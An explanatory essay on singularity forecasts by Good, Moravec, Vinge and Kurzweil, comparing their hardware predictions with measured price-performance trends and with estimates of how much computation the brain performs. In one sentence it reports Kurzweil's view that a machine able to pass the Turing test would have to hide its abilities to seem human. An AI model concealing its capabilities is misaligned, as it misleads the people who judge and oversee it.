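# Whether faster computers and brain research will produce machines that surpass or merge with human minds

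## The forecasts and the steps they share

Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, roboticists and inventors have forecast that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and several have predicted when. The event, or the period that follows it, is usually called the singularity. Because computers are getting cheaper and scientists are learning more about the brain, the forecasters conclude that machines will match the human mind within a few decades and then surpass it. Some add that people will merge with the machines or transfer their minds into them. The best-known versions come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Much of the reasoning is older. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine more intelligent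 than any person would design still more intelligent ones.

### Brains, computers and growth

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike influences the next neuron through a synapse, a junction between the two cells whose strength can change with experience. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for a human brain, and assumed that the synapses hold most of its memory.

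Engineers usually measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), roughly the number of additions or multiplications it completes each second. Older texts use millions of instructions per second (MIPS) or "calculations per second", and the three units are only roughly comparable. The forecasts depend less on the speed of the fastest machine than on price-performance, which is how much computing speed a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum buys.

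A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. If $1,000 buys twice as much computing every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. Such growth makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis rises by equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Moravec and Kurzweil both argue from such graphs, extending the line until it reaches the level of computing they assign to the brain.

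A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The design is loosely based on neurons and synapses. Training adjusts the weights automatically, using data or feedback, so nobody has to write the network's rules by hand. In the 1960s, Good sketched one such scheme, in which an artificial synapse would have a small chance of strengthening by one step if it helped switch a neuron on or off, and a small chance of weakening by one step if it was idle. Today's large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, are neural networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

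### Who forecast what, and for when

Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is among those activities, so the first such machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He expected that its builders would most likely base it on a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does.

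Moravec's dates refer to different events. According to its publisher's description, Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. In the book's first sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted on publication, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. In a paper ten years later, he forecast that home computers would have hardware equal to the brain before 2030. There he compared human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a flood. Arithmetic lies in the drowned lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and physical movement and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise expected robot brains to start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The later forecasts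 therefore leave about twenty years between home computers that match the brain and machines that can do everything people do, so a critic can correctly quote him for 2030 and a defender for 2050.

Moravec (2004) also describes, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, how he revised the hardware date. In the early 1970s he put the brain at about a trillion operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could assemble that much computing in about ten years. By the end of the decade he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years, given the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on special projects and extrapolated from the falling price of ordinary computers instead. He now put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 machine to match it by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s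 he raised the requirement tenfold again, but the date hardly moved because new price data showed costs falling faster than before. The goal became a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030.

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on Vinge's website. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) made the word famous. Vinge presented the essay at a NASA symposium, predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The forecast rests largely on the steady improvement of hardware, for which Vinge cites *Mind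 Children*.

Kurzweil has changed his dates least. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that nobody could tell its written conversation from a person's. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) repeated that date and placed the singularity around 2045. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates and adds that during the 2030s people will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. Kurzweil says, in an account reproduced on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, that the 1999 forecast prompted a Stanford conference of several hundred experts, about 80 per cent of whom agreed that machines would reach the human level but thought it would take a hundred years. In a 2024 radio interview with Science Friday he said that 2029 was now probably too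 late an estimate and that he was sticking with 2045. The latest dated report of his position is a second-hand one in Hungarian, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (24 September 2026). In it he still holds to 2029 and expects a merger with AI that could multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, though his words may be older than the report.

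Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date but changed how he describes the forecast. In 1999 he gave 2029 as the date by which a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of conversation. In a podcast interview transcribed in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he describes the same forecast as one about AGI (artificial general intelligence), a common name for machines that perform cognitive tasks about as well as people. He treats the two as one because he thinks a valid Turing test requires human command of language and common sense, and that a machine able to pass it would be so far ahead in most fields that it would have to hide its abilities to seem human. If the test measures less than he thinks, passing it and reaching AGI are separate forecasts. Kurzweil has a bet about the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they made stricter than the usual ones.

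"Singularity" is an even looser term. Vinge traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating technology approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself defined the event by the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which earlier models of the future no longer apply. For Kurzweil, the singularity is the merger itself, which expands human minds by "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". He says the word is a metaphor for a change too large to comprehend beforehand, and that no rate of change becomes infinite. A weaker sense has since become common in business. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports technology leaders saying that the turning point has already come, meaning that AI now drives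 change faster than people can keep up. That could be true without a merger or a machine that meets Good's definition.

### Three outcomes

The forecasts run together three outcomes that could come apart.

One forecast, made by Good, is that machines will outperform people. It covers only what machines can do and leaves open what happens to people afterwards. Moravec expected a "postbiological" world in which culture passes from one generation of machines to the next and no longer needs human bodies or genes.

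Another forecast is that computers will hold copies of human minds. Such a copy must reproduce one person's brain closely enough to preserve their memories and character. Researchers call it an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a stated level of detail, and use "simulation" more loosely for something that reproduces what a brain does. Good estimated that simulating all of a brain's neurons would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron, but did not propose copying a particular person. Moravec did, because "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us," and he described an operation in which the patient stays conscious while the mind moves from brain to machine. A copy might run faster than the original without being any cleverer. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and remarked that a dog's mind running at very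 high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight.

The last step is that people join themselves to machines through a brain–computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. The forecasters all expect some such partnership but disagree about its purpose. Good saw close teamwork between people and computers as the best arrangement available until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge saw partnership as another way to reach superhuman intelligence, probably a much easier one than pure AI, since it builds on brains that already work. Kurzweil sees joining with machines as the end goal, and as the reason people will not end up competing with AI. Moravec also expected a symbiosis, but thought that whether humans took part would matter little in the long run.

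### The shared argument

None of these authors sets the case out as a list, and they lean on its parts unequally. Put together, it has five premises.

1. **Computing keeps getting cheaper.** Kurzweil's version is the law of accelerating returns: technologies, and computing above all, improve exponentially or faster because each stage helps to build the next. Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the observation that transistors steadily shrink and computers grow more powerful as a result, as one chapter of a longer trend that began before transistors and will outlast them. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reposting a 2005 review of Kurzweil, calls Moore's law the key to the whole argument about AI. Moravec adds a claim about the past. From 1960 to 1990 the computers available to most AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, he says, and that is why the field disappointed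 for thirty years.

2. **The brain's capacity is finite, and people can estimate it.** Moravec reached his figure of 100 million MIPS by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. An estimate of this sort is what turns a falling price into a date.

3. **Brain research or some other source supplies the software.** Here the forecasters differ most. Good relied on a network that learns. Kurzweil points both to a growing knowledge of biology and to large language models. Moravec wanted to build up robots in stages that parallel the evolution of the brain, as he explained in replies to commentators that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published with his paper. Vinge expected false starts, and inferred that thinking machines would come only after hardware had passed the brain by a wide margin.

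4. **The resulting machines pass the human level and keep improving.** Good's feedback argument is the source of this step. Vinge's addition is that each round would take less time than the one before.

5. **People can connect brains to machines, or transfer minds into them.** Kurzweil needs the connection, and Moravec's operation needs the transfer.

The first four premises are enough for machines to outperform people, and the software can come from any source. Copying a person demands more at the third step, because it requires detailed knowledge of that person's brain, but it can succeed even if no machine ever improves itself. Joining people to machines requires a working connection. How much that connection adds to anyone's intelligence depends on the machine, so Kurzweil's millionfold expansion requires every premise on the list.

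Copying also assumes functionalism, which the list leaves out. This is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so the same mind could exist in different materials. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines generally agreed on something close to this, that minds can exist outside biology. For Moravec, the evidence that a machine has a mind is its behaviour, whatever it is made of.

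### The objection that computers understand nothing

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection to this assumption in 1980. He argued that a computer only follows instructions for rearranging symbols, and that these instructions identify the symbols by their form. A computer could therefore give all the right answers without understanding what the symbols mean.

"Understanding" can mean using a concept correctly, having internal states that represent the world, or grasping meaning consciously. Searle's objection is that computers lack the last of these. A program might still use every concept correctly, so his objection does not rule out machines that outperform people at any task judged by its results. Vinge drew the more drastic conclusion that if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose is right, "we might never see a Singularity", only very powerful hardware that never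 wakes up. Unlike Searle's objection, Penrose's argument would also limit what machines could do, because it holds that human thought does things no algorithm can do.

Searle's objection would be most damaging to the idea of copying a person's brain. A program that reproduced the brain might talk, remember and plan as that person did, with no mind there to understand any of it. Copying would then fail as a way to survive death.

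If Searle is right, the forecast that people will merge with machines would still partly hold, because the living brain would keep understanding what it already understood and would have a faster machine to use. But Kurzweil expects the nonbiological portions of the mind to supply thousands of times more cognitive capacity than the biological ones, and consciousness to expand along with intelligence. On Searle's view, the added capacity would be only calculation, and a person who replaced the biological part with more of it would lose understanding.

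## How fast computing power gets cheaper

### How the forecasters drew their curves

Moravec and Kurzweil both started from a list of old machines. Moravec took 150 calculators and computers built between 1900 and 1997, worked out how many MIPS $1,000 would have bought with each, and plotted the results. The points curved upwards on his graph, where steady exponential growth would have made a straight line. Mechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain over hand calculation by 1940, and the computing a given sum bought grew a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. The doubling time fell from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

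In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) did the same with 49 well-known machines and found a similar bend. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

If computing per dollar starts at P₀ and doubles every D years, then after t years it has reached

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/D)

Exponential growth means that D stays the same. Moravec and Kurzweil both thought D was getting smaller, which is a stronger claim.

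Kurzweil also had a theory of why D shrinks. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Each quantity then grows in proportion to its own size, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The growth rate now rises with spending, and Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and under eleven months by 2025.

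### Moore's law and its successors

Moore's law is narrower than either curve because it covers only the number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in the mid-1960s that this number was doubling every 12 months and in the mid-1970s revised the period to about 24 months, as Kurzweil recounts in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). Kurzweil reckoned that the smaller circuits also ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled every two years, equivalent to doubling every year.

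Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. In his account, any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its physical limits. Computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached the integrated circuit. Each time one technology neared its limits, another took over, so growth remained exponential overall. As the next technology, he proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

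Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published articles explaining why progress would soon stop. They were right about the obstacles, but laboratories had found solutions years earlier, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec gave them little weight.

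Critics object that such a curve describes the past and is not a law. Kurzweil quotes one of them, Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". On this view, chips improved on schedule because companies planned and paid for it, and companies could stop when it was no longer profitable. Moravec's history partly supports this view, since he says that doubling every two years became a pace firms had to match or lose business. Kurzweil replies that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until they run out of food, whereas technology builds on its own past achievements and on the variety of its surroundings, which are practically unlimited.

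That reply gives some reason to expect a successor to each technology, but not to expect that it will arrive on time or improve at the old rate. The weak point in Kurzweil's model is the assumption that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. It will produce less if good ideas get harder to find. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, for example, W would rise only as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

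A separate price series, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in 2008 and AI Impacts summarises, shows MIPS per dollar rising tenfold every 5.6 years on average, or doubling every 1.7 years. Progress slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up to tenfold every 3.5 years. The rapid progress of the 1990s was therefore real, but it followed a slowdown and need not have been part of a steady acceleration.

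### What happened after the forecasts

The best data on the years since come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects figures on AI. It studied 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. These chips do many calculations at once, which suits both video games and neural networks. Epoch AI found that their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. That difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that it partly reflected laboratories switching to better GPUs. For the best-value GPUs in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

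A later study by Epoch AI covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total computing performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

Part of the gap between 2.46 and 1.7 comes from the number format. Numbers stored in fewer bits need less circuitry to multiply. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* lists one graphics card at 1.64 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, 104.8 trillion on 32-bit numbers, 838 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 1,680 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Epoch's GPU study counted 32-bit operations. Its study of sales multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so halving the bits to double the speed doesn't raise a chip's score. But that method does count tensor cores, which are circuits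 specialised for multiplying blocks of numbers, and they double the score of the card HMC Tech describes.

The choice of chips also matters. The GPU study gave every model equal weight, including gaming cards, while the sales study covers 24 AI chips and weights each by spending. For most chips in the sales study, Epoch estimated what buyers paid, but for those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it used the cost of buying them from manufacturers, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. Electricity and cooling are a further cost, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of Epoch's hardware data, also leaves out.

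The 1.7-year figure is weak evidence of a new acceleration. The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. It was 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as Blackwell, NVIDIA's new generation of chips, took over the market. The average also rises when buyers switch to better chips that already exist. Buyers who stayed with NVIDIA's H100 got only about 25 per cent more computing power per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. However, Epoch finds that NVIDIA's GB300 has 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 for 5.5 times the price. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar over about nine years, again a doubling roughly every 1.7 years, though the P100 had no tensor cores and adding them was a one-time improvement.

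Small differences in doubling time matter a lot over decades. The table applies three doubling times to the 27 years from 1999, when Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to 2026.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 27 years | Growth in computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (the late-1990s pace) | 27 | about 130 million times |
| 1.7 years (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 15.9 | about 60,000 times |
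| 2.46 years (470 GPUs, 2006–2021) | 11 | about 2,000 times |

The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, is still a doubling time of 1.7 years, based on data that end in 2025. Computing has therefore continued to get exponentially cheaper, which supports the weaker half of Kurzweil's law. But the doubling time has not kept shrinking. It rose from about one year in the late 1990s to around two, although under his formula it should have fallen below one.

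### Why the pace slowed

The main physical cause is the end of Dennard scaling, a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by 30 per cent, it switches about 1.4 times as fast, uses half the power and takes up half the area, so each square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. For thirty years this let engineers make chips faster while fitting more transistors on them.

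Dennard's rule stopped working in the mid-2000s, because engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking current while switched off. Faster switching now meant more heat. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification gives a top clock rate of 2.41 billion cycles a second, which personal computers had already reached in the early 2000s. The card gets its speed from 21,760 small processing units working side by side. Kurzweil's fourfold gain every two years had relied on circuits doubling in both number and speed. That was generous even under Dennard's rule, which gives only 1.4 times the speed for each halving of area. Without the gain in speed, the fourfold gain becomes a doubling every two years, which is not far from what Epoch measured.

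Chip plants have also become much more expensive. In 1998 Moravec reported that a new one cost close to a billion dollars, and a leading plant now costs well over ten times that. He read the high cost as a sign of fierce competition, and correctly added that less expensive plants could make the same circuits, though the circuits would cost more. But the forecasts depend on price, so more expensive circuits would still delay the machines they predict.

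Memory speed has improved more slowly than computing speed. Epoch AI found that the rate at which AI chips can move data to and from memory doubles about every 4.1 years, while their computing speed doubles every 2.3 years. Over twelve years, that makes a chip about 37 times faster at arithmetic but only about eight times faster at moving data. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and it often keeps chips running well below their advertised speed. Recent designs seem to have eased the problem for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, on an index that takes account of memory and the links between chips, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

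Specialised design made up for part of the slowdown. Neural networks still work with imprecise numbers, so designers could give up precision that scientific computing needs and use the circuitry for more multiplications. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that doubling time for AI hardware measured at a fixed 16 bits, and attributes it to growing transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs made for AI. Shorter number formats and tensor cores added further gains. Designers cannot keep shortening numbers for long, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and few shorter formats remain.

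A successor took over from ordinary processors, as Kurzweil predicted, but it was still made of silicon transistors and was good at a narrower range of work.

### Have the hardware forecasts come true?

Moravec's forecast of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, in home computers before 2030 has come true as far as speed goes. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a card for gaming PCs, went on sale on 30 January 2025 for $1,999, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* gives its 32-bit speed as 104.8 trillion FLOP/s, just over 10¹⁴. Moravec wanted the machine's "brains" to cost about $1,000, and the card's price was close to that in 1998 dollars, since US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998 and 2025. An instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, and the card reaches its peak speed only when thousands of units have similar work to do at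 once. Still, looking 27 years ahead, he was right to within a small factor and about five years too cautious. His forecast required slower progress than Kurzweil's. He says $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, so reaching 100 million by 2030 required a doubling every 18 months.

Moravec also thought a brain-like machine would need about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, a ratio he believed had held throughout the history of computing. For 100 million MIPS, that is 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that.

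The price has also risen since the launch. By August 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $4,288, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026), which mentions rising memory costs. At that price, a dollar buys less than half the speed it bought at launch. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the cheapest in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), a survey of ten countries published on 2 November, found that graphics cards in general cost 35 per cent more than three months earlier.

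Gaming cards had stopped improving on this measure even before the shortage. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the previous model, the RTX 4090, at 82.58 trillion operations a second for $1,600. The post labels these as 8-bit operations, but the number is the card's 32-bit speed. That is about 52 billion operations a second per dollar, the same as the RTX 5090 at its list price.

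Kurzweil's hardware forecast has failed so far. The model in his 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. Elsewhere in the essay, and in Scientific American, he gives a date of around 2020. In January 2025, $999 bought an RTX 5080 graphics card, which PC Gamer lists at 1,801 trillion AI operations a second, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵. That is one-eleventh of his forecast, and the count is generous because NVIDIA's AI ratings use 4-bit numbers and assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Using that count is fair to Kurzweil, who assumed that arithmetic suited to neural networks would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary arithmetic. In 32-bit operations per dollar, the RTX 5090 at list price falls short of his forecast by a factor of about 380. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would shrink either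 gap by less than half.

Closing an elevenfold gap takes about three and a half doublings. At the rates Epoch measured, computers would reach the milestone predicted for 2023 between 2031 and 2033, if the price rises of 2026 turn out to be temporary. The next milestone looks out of reach. Kurzweil wrote in 2008 that the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. To get there from the RTX 5080 at the same price, performance would have to double every four or five months.

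The slower pace also weakens Kurzweil's argument that it hardly matters if his estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by orders of magnitude, because growth will soon make up the difference. A hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years with yearly doubling, but by about sixteen years with a doubling every 2.46 years.

### The total amount of computing

Since 2023 the amount of computing power in the world has grown much faster than its price has fallen, because people have spent far more on it. According to Epoch's sales data, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending grew 16-fold (four doublings), while performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings). Together these increases multiplied the computing power sold each quarter by about 40, and higher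 spending accounted for roughly three-quarters of the doublings.

This also tests Kurzweil's double exponential, in which higher spending makes prices fall faster. Spending rose more steeply than he could have expected, but prices fell at about the same rate as in the longer record. There is little sign of the effect so far, though three years may be too short for the new money to produce better chips.

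Epoch AI compares different chips using H100-equivalents, each defined in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

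The computing used to train the leading language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year. Computing per dollar therefore grows by about 43 per cent a year, close to the rate Epoch found for chips. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending, which cannot outgrow income indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If spending on chips held level, annual sales of computing power would grow by about half each year instead of more than doubling.

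Moravec expected neither the speed nor the source of this growth. In 1998 he thought the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He therefore thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on single clusters of chips to train their models. Moravec did foresee that such spending could pay off because a developer can train a program once on a very large computer and then copy the result to any number of smaller ones. Machines can therefore reach a given level of ability long before anyone can buy a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, though the price of computing then limits how many machines people can afford to run.

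## How much computation the human brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by many orders of magnitude. Moravec's is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, Kurzweil's is about a hundred times higher, and one published figure reaches 10⁴³. Some of the disagreement is about biology, but more of it comes from people answering different questions, because performing the brain's tasks may take far less computation than reproducing the way the brain performs them.

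### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec looked for a piece of the brain whose job engineers could already do with a program. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the rest of the brain. On Moravec's account each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

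1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

A human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly 100,000 times that of a retina. Multiplying an estimated 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure for the brain allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that would each do the job of about a thousand neurons. As a check he used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's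 figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to the scaling from retina to brain because he counted only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons in the brain as in the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be ten or a hundred times too small, but a smaller ratio makes it too large. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should get as much computation as it can out of each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. He granted that the retina is untypical and that the error could go either way.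 The retina may do unusually dense computation because vision matters so much, or it may do less than other tissue of the same volume because it has to stay transparent.

Moravec also told a commentator that his method covers every mechanism in the tissue, known or unknown, unless "the retina provides results no one yet suspects." The retina turned out to do much more than detect edges and motion. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists several examples: the retina anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to changes in lighting, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

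Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimates that one such network for salamanders uses about 10⁷ FLOP/s per fibre and one for primates about 10⁸, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second. At those rates, a whole retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the upper figure matches Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Scaling up from the retina to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

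Carlsmith treats these numbers as weak evidence that a lot of computation is required, and that seems right. The networks predict the retina's spikes, which may be harder than extracting the same information from an image, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. An image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object uses about as much computation as the salamander network does for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels.

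Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method, in which he finds a part of the brain whose job a program can do, then scales up. He also tries it on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier uses about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The other inputs are mostly guesses. In his middle case, he supposes that fully human recognition would take 100 times as much computing, and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his other cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a summary of the study, he calls his inputs "very made-up".

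### Counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computation from the number of connections between neurons. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by about 1,000 connections each to get 10¹⁴ connections, and supposes that each can act 200 times a second because a neuron takes about five milliseconds to reset. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, which he rounds to 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near*. For a simulation good enough to preserve someone's personality, he allows 1,000 calculations per signal, or 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He also gives lower estimates, between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, based on programs that imitate particular brain regions, such as those that locate sounds.

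Kurzweil's figure of 200 a second is doubtful because it is how often a connection could act, and real neurons fire far less often. Each spike uses energy, and by one calculation that Carlsmith cites, the energy supply can support only about 0.16 spikes a second on average for each neuron in the cortex. At 1.8 a second, these neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. With a rate of 0.1 to 1, Kurzweil's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second, no more than Moravec's estimate.

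Carlsmith's mechanistic method is a more careful version of the same count. He adds up the computing needed for signals crossing synapses, for determining whether neurons fire, and for learning.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synapses** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
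| FLOP/s per neuron for firing | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for firing, with 10¹¹ neurons** | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| **FLOP/s for learning** | under 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low figure of one operation per spike comes from the simplest account of a synapse, in which a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount. A program can do that with one addition. The high figure includes complications, such as the way the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, for which one engineer allows 40 operations. For firing, the low figure is based on the kind of unit found in artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds. The high figure is based on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the currents that produce a spike. The model takes about 120 operations to simulate each tenth of a millisecond.

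The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side take perhaps three to five operations per update. The method engineers use to train artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 operations per spike would cover learning too. Adding the three parts would raise the total by a factor of three at most, which he ignores because the inputs are far less certain. His range for the brain is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

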